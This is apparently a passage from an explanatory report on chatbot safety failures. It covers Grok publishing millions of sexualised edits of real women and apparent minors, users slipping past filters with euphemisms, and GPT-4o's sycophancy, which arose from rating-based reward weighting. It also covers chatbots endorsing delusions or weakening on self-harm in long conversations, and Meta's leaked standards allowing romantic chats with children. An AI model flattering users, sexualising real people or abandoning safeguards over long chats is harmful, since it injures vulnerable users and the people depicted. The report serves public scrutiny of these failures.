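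When xAI quietly restored the permission to make politically incorrect claims after its apology, it also narrowed the terms. Such claims now needed support from "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The revised prompt also told Grok to assume bias in posts on X as well as in the media, and allowed it to ignore users who demanded a partisan answer. These additions address two of the weaknesses of July 8, unsupported claims and users steering the replies, so the permission's return does not show that the original wording was harmless.

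### What outsiders still can't check

xAI published the appended instructions after the event, but not the code that had appended them. Nobody outside the company can tell why the old text was still there, or whether it came before or after the published prompt in Grok's input. Nor can they confirm that both sets of instructions were active together. If the old text replaced the published prompt, the published line had nothing to do with the worst posts. If the old text was added to it, the two may have reinforced each other.

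It is also unclear whether anyone tested the update. xAI said it evaluates changes to Grok before release, and it described tests of new models in some detail, including trials of Grok's prompt against the range of characters found on X. But it did not describe any test of the July 7 code update, and the remedies it listed included new "pre-release processes".

To repeat xAI's experiments, an outsider would need the version of the model that was running on July 8, the complete input it received, not only the appended lines, and the threads in which it replied. X has deleted many of those replies. Babuschkin had defended open prompts in February by saying that users should see what xAI was asking Grok to do. In July, users could see only part of those instructions until four days after the update.

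### Consequences

Turkey reacted fastest. A court ordered the telecommunications authorities to block access to Grok and told X to remove 50 of its posts. Investigators cited the country's law against insulting the president, which carries up to four years in prison. Michigan Public, citing Reuters, described the block as partial. The order was therefore aimed at insults to Turkey's leaders and had little to do with the antisemitic posts that dominated coverage elsewhere.

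Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said he would ask the European Commission to investigate xAI under the EU's Digital Services Act, and raised the possibility of banning X in Poland. Both governments were reacting to posts in their own languages, which received far less attention in the American press.

In the United States, the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights group that had defended Musk earlier in the year, called the update "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic". Stancil said he was considering a lawsuit against X. Linda Yaccarino, X's chief executive and another target of Grok's sexual remarks, resigned on July 9. She gave no reason, and there is no good evidence that the posts were why she left.

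Because of the incident, xAI lost a contract to provide Grok to employees of the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for the US government. But in the same month the company announced a contract worth up to $200 million with the Department of Defense, which made similar agreements with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The GSA later reached an agreement that makes Grok available to federal agencies until March 2027.

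## What happened when Grok could edit photographs of real people?

Grok had been undressing women in photographs for at least two months by the time it praised Hitler in July 2025. Users of X tagged it under a woman's picture with a request such as "remove her clothes", and it replied in the thread with an edited version that showed her in underwear or a bikini. Around New Year 2026 these requests became a craze. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and by the most cautious of the large estimates 1.8 million of them were sexualised pictures of women. xAI had given Grok the ability to edit photographs in the spring of 2025, had not stopped the abuse after the press described it, and made editing easier to find in December. There is no good evidence that it also loosened a filter just before the craze.

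### From drawing pictures to editing other people's

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), a report on an investigation under the country's privacy law, gives the most complete timeline of Grok's image features. In August 2024 Grok gained an image generator running on another company's model. The Guardian's *Grok doesn’t reject prompts depicting violent and explicit content* reported that the generator drew politicians and celebrities in ways ChatGPT would have blocked and lacked most of the industry's usual safeguards. At first only paying subscribers could use the generator. In December 2024 xAI replaced the model with its own, Aurora.

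In March 2025 xAI extended image generation to @Grok, the public account that people tag in threads on X. About a month later, @Grok could also edit photographs. A new model, Grok Imagine, followed in July. It kept faces in edited pictures closer to the originals, which made fakes of real people more convincing. In August xAI added a "Spicy" mode to Grok's website that allowed adult content including full nudity, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics. On December 23 and 24, X put an "Edit Image" button on the pictures in its feed, including those posted by other people.

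The public account mattered more than any of the other changes. A picture made in a private chat with Grok stays private unless the user shares it, but when someone tags @Grok, the picture appears in the thread, where the woman in it and her followers may see it. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that tagged Grok between December 25 and January 1. About 95 percent were replies, and 97.5 percent of those replies came from someone other than the original poster.

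Some of the targets were teenagers who had posted a picture of themselves and asked Grok for a harmless edit, such as making them a ballerina. Men then added their own requests under the same post, which ranged from putting the teenager in an SS uniform to depicting explicit sexual abuse. Grok complied with all the requests that Bouchaud lists.

The filters were poorly suited to such requests. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it screened both prompts and outputs, for example with classifiers that looked for words such as "child". But "put her in a bikini" contains no such word, even if the photograph shows a 12-year-old. X's own defence against child abuse images mainly compared uploads with a database of known illegal pictures. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, explains that a picture Grok had just made would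 not be in the database.

With most image tools, a person who wants to humiliate someone has to make the picture, save it and post it under their own account. On X, a user could create and publish the picture with a single line of text, and it appeared under Grok's name. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok’d* notes that ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana, which have basic filters, were "far less visibly abused at scale". Abuse of those tools is also harder to see, because they don't publish their pictures in a public thread. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites reporting that people have also used ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to strip women down to bikinis. Better filters and the lack of automatic publication probably each explain part of the difference in scale.

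### The warnings before December

The clearest warning came on May 6, 2025, when Maiberg (2025) reported for 404 Media, in *Grok AI allegedly misused to ‘Remove Clothes’ from women’s photos on X*, that Grok was undressing women in public replies. Kolin Koltai, a researcher at Bellingcat, had noticed the practice, which seems to have caught on first in Kenya. Newcombe reported in Gizmodo that dozens of users were doing it at that point. Grok would not generate fully nude images but would show the women in lingerie.

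After the report, Grok began answering such requests with "I can't help with that", according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*. xAI had therefore probably seen the problem and responded, but its response was too narrow or didn't last. In June a post about Grok undressing women drew more than 27 million views. A worker on Grok's image generator told the Post that requests to "undress" someone had been common since the spring, and estimated that Grok complied about 90 percent of the time. This is one anonymous person's impression, and it may combine requests from X and the app.

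More warnings followed over the summer and autumn. Spitfire News' *Is Grok liable for sexual harassment?* described how users had targeted a woman through Grok, and quoted the legal scholar Mary Anne Franks, who expected X to remain "one of the worst offenders". On September 23 Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged* (2025) summarised a Business Insider investigation based on more than 30 current and former xAI workers. Twelve of them had come across sexually explicit material in their work, including users' requests for images of child sexual abuse.

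Victims' advocates also objected to the new "spicy" modes. Ding and colleagues report that these advocates were alarmed by the "predictable proliferation" of intimate fakes, but don't say when the advocates raised the concern, so it is weaker evidence of what xAI knew in advance.

X's safety teams repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, according to two people who spoke to Siddiqui and colleagues. The teams also had trouble finding out whom to contact at xAI, where the AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Neither company responded to the Post's questions, and the article doesn't date these warnings.

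xAI's own paperwork is better evidence, because the company gave it to a regulator. Its privacy assessment of Grok acknowledged that someone could use the system to make photorealistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. It rated the occasional production of sexualised fakes as a "low" risk, given the safeguards. One of those safeguards was a limit on how much people could do without logging in, so that xAI could trace and ban abusers. That is a sensible precaution against a few bad actors, but it does little against a crowd. The assessment also left out @Grok, which xAI considered merely another way to reach existing features. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada disagreed, on the ground that a picture in a public thread affects the person in it quite differently from one in a private chat.

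The edit button drew complaints as soon as it appeared in December. On Christmas Day, a week before the worst of the surge, PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that people could neither opt out of having their pictures edited nor be notified when it happened. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) quotes a user who announced the same day that she would stop posting pictures on X.

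### Did xAI loosen a filter in December?

The Canadian findings describe a new button in December but no change in which images Grok would generate. They rely largely on what the two companies told the commissioner, and the companies had little reason to volunteer it if they had relaxed a filter. But the press had reported Grok making the same edits in response to similar prompts more than seven months before the button appeared.

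Demand also seems to have changed more than the filter did. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before December 31 and more than 4.4 million in the nine days starting on that date, a fourteenfold increase. The button was already live for most of the earlier period, so its arrival can't explain the jump on its own. The button also sent users to Grok's website, whereas the @Grok account posted these images on X.

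On December 31, Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini, made with Grok, and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. Conger and colleagues report that interest surged that day. Musk's posts can't explain all of that interest. AI Forensics says the requests had been escalating throughout December, and press coverage in the first days of January must have shown many people what Grok could do.

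If xAI loosened anything, it did so earlier. The company originally told several teams to skip sexual material when reviewing Grok's work, so that the chatbot wouldn't learn to produce it. Two of the Post's sources said this had changed by the summer of 2025, and one of them was told that labelling AI-made nudes was fine. A former employee quoted in The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* said that Musk had pushed for a less restricted model because he saw safety measures as censorship. These accounts come from anonymous former staff, but the Spicy mode of August is consistent with them. But Grok was already putting women in lingerie in May, before the reported change, so the relaxed rules may have made the edits worse without making them possible.

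xAI gave the commissioner a different explanation. "Adversarial users", it said, had got round the safeguards with innocent-sounding words such as "paint" and "floss". Some people evidently did use such euphemisms, the second of them for bikinis as thin as dental floss. But Bouchaud found Grok obeying requests that were entirely plain, and AI Forensics stresses that users had no need to circumvent anything. A filter that lets through "put her in a tiny black bikini" has not been outwitted.

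The surge therefore came mainly from a new feature reaching a much larger audience. xAI added photo editing to a public account without a filter that could recognise undressing, only partly fixed the problem in May, and then promoted the feature. Only xAI could rule out a further change in December, by running a before-and-after test.

### Counting the images

Everyone who measured the surge had to decide what counts as sexualised, and most relied on AI to sort the pictures.

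Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that Grok had posted between December 25 and January 1 and used one of Google's Gemini models to assess whether each showed a person, how old that person looked and what they were wearing. The model classed 53 percent as showing people in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini, and a manual check of 100 images gave consistent results. Two percent showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, though not necessarily undressed. Bouchaud looked through that group by hand and identified 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young. The collection was not exhaustive, and Bouchaud makes no claims about images outside it.

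Reuters reviewed ten minutes of requests to Grok on January 2 and found 102 attempts to put women in bikinis. That is about 600 an hour if the rate held, but such a short sample could easily be unrepresentative, and Grok may not have produced an image for every attempt.

Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies deepfakes, examined 24 hours of the account's output on January 5 and 6. She found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Some later reports, including one by Indicator, a publication on digital deception, gave 6,700 as the total for the whole day, which would understate her count by a factor of 24. TechSpot adds that Oh considered 85 percent of Grok's images sexualised. The two figures imply about 190,000 images of all kinds a day, well under half the average that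 Conger and colleagues found, so she may have seen only part of the account's output.

Conger and colleagues at the New York Times ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to detect women and one to classify images as sexual or not. They then checked a selection by eye. They concluded that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million posts (41 percent) probably contained sexualised images of women.

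The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that Musk unsuccessfully sued in 2023 and whose case he has appealed, produced the most quoted figure, of about 23,000 sexualised images of children. It did not find 23,000 such images. It found 101, in a random sample of 20,000, and scaled them up to the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted between December 29 and January 8. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the group's table, which gives the result as 23,338:

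(101 ÷ 20,000) × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300.

Scaling up a random sample is a sound method, but with only 101 cases, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000. Judging age from a picture adds an error that nobody has measured. Bouchaud's 30 images, scaled up similarly, would give only about 7,000. That sample was not random and came from slightly earlier dates, and Bouchaud judged images by clothing, while CCDH also counted sexual poses. The gap still shows how much the estimate depends on definitions and on who judges the images. By any of these estimates, Grok published thousands of sexualised images of apparent children in under two weeks.

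| Source | Period | Material examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | December 25 to January 1 | 20,000 images | 53% showed minimal attire, 2% a person who looked 18 or younger |
| Reuters | Ten minutes on January 2 | Requests to Grok | 102 attempts to put women in bikinis |
| Oh | 24 hours on January 5 and 6 | Images from @Grok | About 6,700 sexualised images an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | December 31 to January 8 | 525,000 images, scaled to 4.4 million | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women |
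| CCDH | December 29 to January 8 | 20,000 images, scaled to 4.6 million | About 3 million sexualised images, 23,000 of them of apparent children |

CCDH classed 65 percent of images as sexualised, compared with the newspaper's 41 percent, partly because CCDH included men and children. It also counted any revealing swimwear. According to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, the group did not try to establish whether the people shown had agreed. Some had, including Musk, so "3 million sexualised images" does not mean 3 million victims. But only 6 percent of the images in Bouchaud's collection showed recognisable public figures, so most of them probably showed ordinary users or minor influencers.

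For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, once one of the largest sites for sexual fakes of real people, hosted about 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. X produced several times that number of images every day, though videos take more work to make than images, and many of the images on X were milder.

### xAI's replies in January

X told the Canadian commissioner that it started its crisis procedure on December 28 and began searching for offending posts. The company said almost nothing in public. Grok's account posted an apology for a sexualised picture of two girls, whose ages it estimated to be between 12 and 16. A user had asked Grok to write the apology, as Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology”* (2026) points out, but many people took it for an admission by xAI. On January 2 the account also posted that it had found "lapses in safeguards" and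 was urgently fixing them, as Fatimah (2026) reports in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*. When Reuters asked about images of children, xAI replied "Legacy Media Lies", according to *Elon Musk’s Grok AI floods X with sexualised photos of women*.

Musk was still joking about the craze on January 2, when he wrote that he couldn't stop laughing at a picture of a toaster in a bikini. The next day he placed the responsibility on users, warning that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". Users are to blame for requesting abusive pictures, but the warning did not address Grok's role in making and publishing them. It also covered only illegal content, and many countries' laws did not clearly forbid a fake picture of an adult in a bikini.

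On the night of January 8 to 9, X stopped @Grok from making images for anyone without a paid subscription. Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*, quotes critics who called the change "insulting" and "not effective". Verified accounts made 22 percent of the images before the change and practically all of them afterwards, so the change probably reduced the total considerably. But people without a subscription could still use the "Edit Image" button or Grok's own app and website.

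xAI says it did more than that on January 8. It told the commissioner that it had also stopped @Grok from answering requests for sexualised fakes of identifiable people. The log kept by Futurism says the opposite, that paying users could still undress people on command. The block may have been real but leaky. AI Forensics found that the share of @Grok's images showing people in minimal attire had dropped from about half to under 10 percent by January 13 and 14, when X was only about to announce its broader restrictions. A paywall alone would not obviously change what the remaining users asked for, so some filter had probably begun to work.

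In either case, the company took 11 days from the start of its crisis procedure to introduce these measures. The July shutdown, when Grok's text replies stopped before its images did, suggests that xAI could have switched off images alone. Its reasons for leaving image editing on are unknown. The surge helped the business in at least one way, since daily downloads of the Grok app were 72 percent higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same period in December. Siddiqui and colleagues also report that Musk had been pressing staff to increase the time people spent with Grok. That gives the company a motive for delay, though nobody has produced evidence that it acted on it.

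On January 14 Musk wrote that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". He added that Grok refused to make anything illegal and that "adversarial hacking" of prompts sometimes produced something unexpected. His denial concerned naked images, and the images of children that Bouchaud found on X mostly showed bikinis or transparent clothes, so they don't strictly contradict it. Material from Grok's separate app is harder to reconcile with the denial. AI Forensics examined about 2,000 conversations there, most of them containing nudity or sexual activity, and reported images of suspected minors to the French authorities.

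Later that day X announced that nobody, paying or not, could use @Grok to produce images of real people in revealing clothing. The company promised to block such images in its other tools only where they were illegal. Siddiqui and colleagues found that Americans could still make them in the Grok app, and journalists soon found other gaps. xAI nevertheless told the Canadian commissioner that on January 14 it had extended its safeguards to all users of the app and website.

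### The national blocks

Indonesia became the first country to block Grok on January 10, the day after news of the paywall. Its communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called sexual deepfakes made without consent a serious violation of human rights and dignity. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Malaysia followed on January 11, after an investigation into images its authorities called "indecent, grossly offensive, or otherwise harmful." The blocks suggest that neither government regarded the paywall as a remedy.

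The Philippines blocked Grok on January 16, two days after X announced its broader restrictions, citing its laws against child pornography and cybercrime. It was the first to lift its block, on January 21, after xAI committed to removing certain tools to protect children. Malaysia restored access on January 23, after X announced additional safety measures, and Indonesia let the service resume on February 1. Britain, the European Union and California left Grok available and opened investigations.

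## What happened when OpenAI and Meta relaxed their chatbots' rules?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, although some of its testers had sensed that something was off. Their doubts are public because OpenAI published two accounts of its decision to release the update. xAI explained what went wrong with Grok in July 2025, but not who had weighed the risks beforehand. There is written evidence in two other cases: OpenAI's rules for talking to suicidal users, which it revised in 2024 and 2025, and Meta's rules for chatbots that talk to children.

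### The update that made ChatGPT a flatterer

OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of truth or their own interests, but the updated GPT-4o was still sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. These responses are more dangerous than empty praise for a user who is ill or in distress.

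OpenAI traced the problem to the reward signals in the model's post-training. It had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Let w be the share of the reward that comes from users' ratings, so that

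reward = (1 − w) × main score + w × user rating.

If an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 with users, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9, the flattering reply earns more reward once w, the weight on user ratings, passes one third. Training then begins to push the model towards flattery. Two changes that each raise w by 0.2 from zero would both look safe in separate tests. Together they bring w to 0.4, where the flattering reply earns 0.72 and the honest one 0.68.

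OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first and shorter of the two accounts, says the failure happened because OpenAI focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how a user felt about a reply at the time, but can't show whether they later regretted following it. This is consistent with the longer account, but OpenAI called the explanation in that account an early assessment and published no experiments that would let outsiders check it.

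The update did well in most of OpenAI's tests. Its scores on fixed sets of questions, including those on behaviour, generally looked good. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. But the A/B test was a poor check on this change because it measured whether users liked the replies, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on what users liked.

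None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to its favourable numbers than to the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

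The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI did not announce it because it expected the effect to be subtle. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it edited the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a brief fault could reach many people. Neither account identifies anyone the update harmed.

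### OpenAI's rules on suicide and self-harm

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT in which he talked about killing himself. His parents sued OpenAI in August. Their *First Amended Complaint*, filed in October, alleges that OpenAI twice weakened its rules on self-harm before Raine died. Jay Edelson, one of the parents' lawyers, told TIME that this was an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement".

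Whether the rules changed is easier to check than why, because OpenAI has published them.

| Version | Requests for help with self-harm | Users who confide suicidal thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 guidelines | Refuse content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm | Not covered in the passage that the complaint reproduces |
| May 2024 Model Spec | Never encourage or enable self-harm (a hard rule) | Listen, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources, and don't change or quit the conversation (a default) |
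| February 2025 Model Spec | Never encourage or enable self-harm (still a hard rule) | Much the same in more detail, and "never change or quit the conversation" |

The lawyers read the 2022 guidelines as requiring ChatGPT to refuse "any discussion of suicide or self-harm", but the passage they reproduce is narrower. It covers users who "request certain kinds of inappropriate content", and Fortune (2023) described it the same way when the guidelines first became public. A teenager who writes that he feels hopeless has not requested content that promotes self-harm. ChatGPT may still have refused to talk to such users, but the guideline does not show that it did.

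The lawyers' account of May 2024 is better supported. The instruction to stay in the conversation does not appear in the earlier passage, and OpenAI published it five days before launching GPT-4o. But *News Alert* (2025), a summary of the case from the family's side, reverses OpenAI's ranking. It calls staying engaged the "primary directive" and the ban on encouraging self-harm a secondary one, whereas OpenAI made the ban a hard rule and the instruction to stay a default.

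The complaint also treats the February 2025 revision as a downgrade, because OpenAI left self-harm off its list of "disallowed content" and covered it in a section headed "Take extra care in risky situations". The lawyers quote a line from that section about trying to prevent imminent harm, which OpenAI illustrated with gas leaks, unstable scaffolding and chainsaws. The ban on encouraging self-harm appears further down, and its example is a refusal to describe methods of suicide. The same section contains the ban on helping someone build a bomb, so not everything under its mild heading was optional.

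The complaint makes a better argument about how the two instructions interact. In a short exchange, a chatbot can easily refuse to help with self-harm and still offer to listen. Over hundreds of messages, a user may keep returning to the subject, and a model that has learned never to change the topic or leave has fewer ways to resist. OpenAI's February 2025 examples list steering a suicidal user towards another subject as a violation. A humane reason for this is that a person who has just confided in someone may take a change of subject as a rejection. But in September 2025 a group of clinicians recommended that chatbots instead immediately state that they are not human and direct the user to a trusted person or a crisis line.

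Training can also lag behind the written rules. In the first version of the Model Spec, OpenAI wrote that it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", although parts of it came from documents it had used in training. OpenAI therefore had not trained the version of GPT-4o released five days later on the text as published. The lawyers' claim that the Model Spec "reprogrammed" ChatGPT is stronger than this evidence supports.

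*News Alert* connects the second revision with Adam's death by citing his use of ChatGPT. In January 2025 he exchanged a few dozen messages a day with it, and 1.6 percent of them contained language about self-harm. By April he was exchanging 300 a day, and 17 percent contained such language. The increase followed the February revision, but it would look much the same if his condition had been getting worse for other reasons. With only one person's history, there is no comparison to show which explanation is right.

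The complaint also quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was describing its April 25 update, two weeks after Adam died, so that update cannot have contributed to his death. Earlier versions of GPT-4o may have had the same fault in a milder form.

### OpenAI's answer and its own figures

OpenAI answered the lawsuit in November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Its lawyers said the chatbot had told Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that by his own account he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that they also argued he had broken the terms of use and disguised his intentions to get around the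 safety filters.

None of this contradicts the family's main claim, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line 100 times and still give dangerous replies in between. But if Adam did disguise his intentions, those replies would be a case of a user defeating a filter. No court has yet decided whether that is what happened.

The most damaging evidence in the complaint comes from OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5, published in August 2025, included scores for the older GPT-4o. GPT-4o responded safely to 100 percent of requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked a single question, but to only 73.5 percent in conversations of several turns. The multi-turn test was newer and may also have used harder questions, so the length of the conversation may not explain the whole drop. The lower score shows what a better test would have found, but OpenAI published it more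 than a year after launching GPT-4o, so it does not show what the company knew at launch.

On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. It wrote that a model might correctly mention a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that breaks its rules. The company said it had learned this "over time", without giving a date.

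In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many people such failures might affect. Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails* puts the share of weekly users who have conversations about mental health emergencies at 0.07 to 0.15 percent. Of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in the spring, 0.15 percent would be 750,000, and ChatGPT had gained users since then. *News Alert* cites Sam Altman's estimate that 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT before ending their lives. He guessed this number by applying ChatGPT's share of the world's population to the worldwide number of suicides, not by counting conversations.

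OpenAI has added several safeguards since Adam's death:

- Its software sends conversations that show acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply, according to OpenAI (2025).
- ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions.
- OpenAI made emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide part of the standard safety tests for new models.
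- In a later update, OpenAI trained ChatGPT to take account of warning signs from earlier in a conversation when a request looks ordinary in isolation.

The last of these most directly addresses the weakness found in the multi-turn scores. In expert evaluations, an updated GPT-5 gave 52 percent fewer undesired replies about suicide and self-harm than GPT-4o. Readers can't tell from this relative figure how many such replies remained, and OpenAI was again assessing its own product, though with help from more than 170 clinicians.

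### How newer models treat delusional and suicidal users

In *DelusionEval*, independent researchers (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) later tested models from several companies on real conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm, such as delusions, from using chatbots. They cut the transcripts into 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o. For each message from the user, they gave a model the conversation up to that point and had it write the next reply. Another model, GPT-5.1, then judged whether the reply showed one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm.

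The table gives results for six of the models, as percentages of the replies they wrote in the excerpts chosen for each behaviour.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Discouraged self-harm | Facilitated self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 16.6% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 30.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 47.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 37.4% | 0.0% |
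| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 37.4% | 7.0% |
| Replies in the original transcripts | 85.4% | 28.0% | 7.0% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 almost never endorsed a delusion, a large improvement over GPT-4o. But Grok 4.20 endorsed delusions in more than half of its replies, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so nearly as often as GPT-4o. Newer, larger or more deliberate models were not reliably safer. A model could also do well on one behaviour and badly on another. For example, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, endorsed delusions only 9 percent of the time but discouraged self-harm in just 5.7 percent of its replies.

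Even the best models performed worse in longer conversations. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to the excerpts, the share of GPT-5.4's replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent. OpenAI had identified this weakness in August 2025 but evidently had not removed it from GPT-5.4. A reply that fails to discourage self-harm does not necessarily encourage it, and GPT-5.4 never facilitated self-harm in the main test.

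These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers chose conversations that had gone badly. The models also had to continue conversations that another chatbot had steered, and might never have reached that point themselves. The judging was about 78 percent accurate when checked against human ratings. The test could also make the models look safer than they are, because it left out the memory functions that many products use. GPT-4o behaved much better in the test than the chatbots had in the original transcripts. Moore and colleagues expected some of that gap, since they had picked the worst conversations, but they think the lack of memory and system prompts may explain part of it.

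The results for two older models bear on the dispute over OpenAI's rules. The tested version of GPT-4o dates from November 2024, five months before the sycophantic update, and it already endorsed more than a third of the delusions. So when OpenAI restored an earlier version in April 2025, users got a model that was less flattering but still unsafe for some of them. The tested version of GPT-4 Turbo dates from April 2024, before the first Model Spec. If the older rules had protected suicidal users better, it might be expected to do better than GPT-4o. It endorsed delusions half as often, but it also discouraged self-harm less often. A flat refusal might not count as discouragement, and the two models differ in much more than their rules, so the comparison offers mixed support at best for the lawyers' account.

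### Meta's standards for its chatbots

OpenAI published its rules, but Meta's became public through a leak. On August 14, 2025, Reuters reported on *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. Meta's staff and contractors used it to decide which replies were acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots.

Under these standards, a chatbot could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and describe a child as attractive, but it could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Somebody at Meta had therefore considered sexualised conversations with children carefully enough to set an age limit. The standards prohibited hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people because of characteristics such as race. According to one example, a chatbot could write a paragraph arguing that Black people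 are less intelligent than white people.

Reuters reported that Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt with children. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, and should never have been there. He acknowledged that the company had enforced its rules inconsistently. Meta had not revised some other passages that Reuters had raised, including the one about race.

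Stone's explanation is hard to reconcile with the list of people who approved the document. It could still be true, because a lawyer can approve 200 pages without weighing every example. But the examples were meant to show staff how to apply the rules, so an error in them would have affected training directly.

The standards describe what Meta allowed, but an earlier version would be needed to tell whether Meta had relaxed its rules. In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had loosened them at the urging of its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and had made an exception for explicit content in romantic role-play. The newspaper's reporters posed as teenagers and got Meta's chatbots to take part in sexual conversations. Meta called these tests manufactured and unrepresentative, but then restricted sexual role-play for accounts registered to minors.

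Documents from a lawsuit by the state of New Mexico added detail in January 2026. According to Reuters, they include messages from early 2024 in which child safety staff objected to romantic chatbots that played characters under 18. In other messages, colleagues wrote that Zuckerberg wanted looser rules than the staff had proposed and had decided against parental controls, but that he wanted to keep explicit conversations away from younger teenagers. Meta accused the state of quoting selectively. Because the state chose which messages to file, and those about Zuckerberg are colleagues' accounts, the messages are better evidence that staff raised the risk than of why he overruled them.

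### What written rules and test records can prove

A written rule about a danger is good evidence that the company had thought about it. After May 2024, OpenAI could not plausibly claim that it had never imagined a suicidal user asking ChatGPT for help, and Meta could not claim that it had never considered romantic chats with children. Test records can also show what a company did not check. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy but did not test for it before launch, so the favourable results of April 2025 show only that the update did well on other measures.

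It is much harder to prove that a change in the rules caused a particular harm. One cannot tell from Meta's standards how often its chatbots flirted with children, or whether they would have done so less under stricter standards. In Adam Raine's case, one would have to know how ChatGPT would have answered him under the earlier rules, and whether different answers would have changed what he did. OpenAI could investigate how the answers would have differed by replaying his messages to models from before and after each revision, much as Moore and colleagues did with other people's conversations. But replaying them cannot show whether he would have acted differently, because a different answer in autumn 2024 would have led to a different conversation by the following April.

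## How do developers correct such failures, and do the corrections last?

A developer whose chatbot produces harmful replies can delete them, switch the chatbot off, limit who can use it, change its instructions, filter its output, go back to an older model or train a new one. Fast corrections usually leave the cause in place, while thorough ones take longer or undo other work. Outsiders have repeatedly tested xAI's correction of Grok's image editing and found that it worked fairly well on Grok's public account but poorly in the private tools.

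### Seven ways to correct a chatbot

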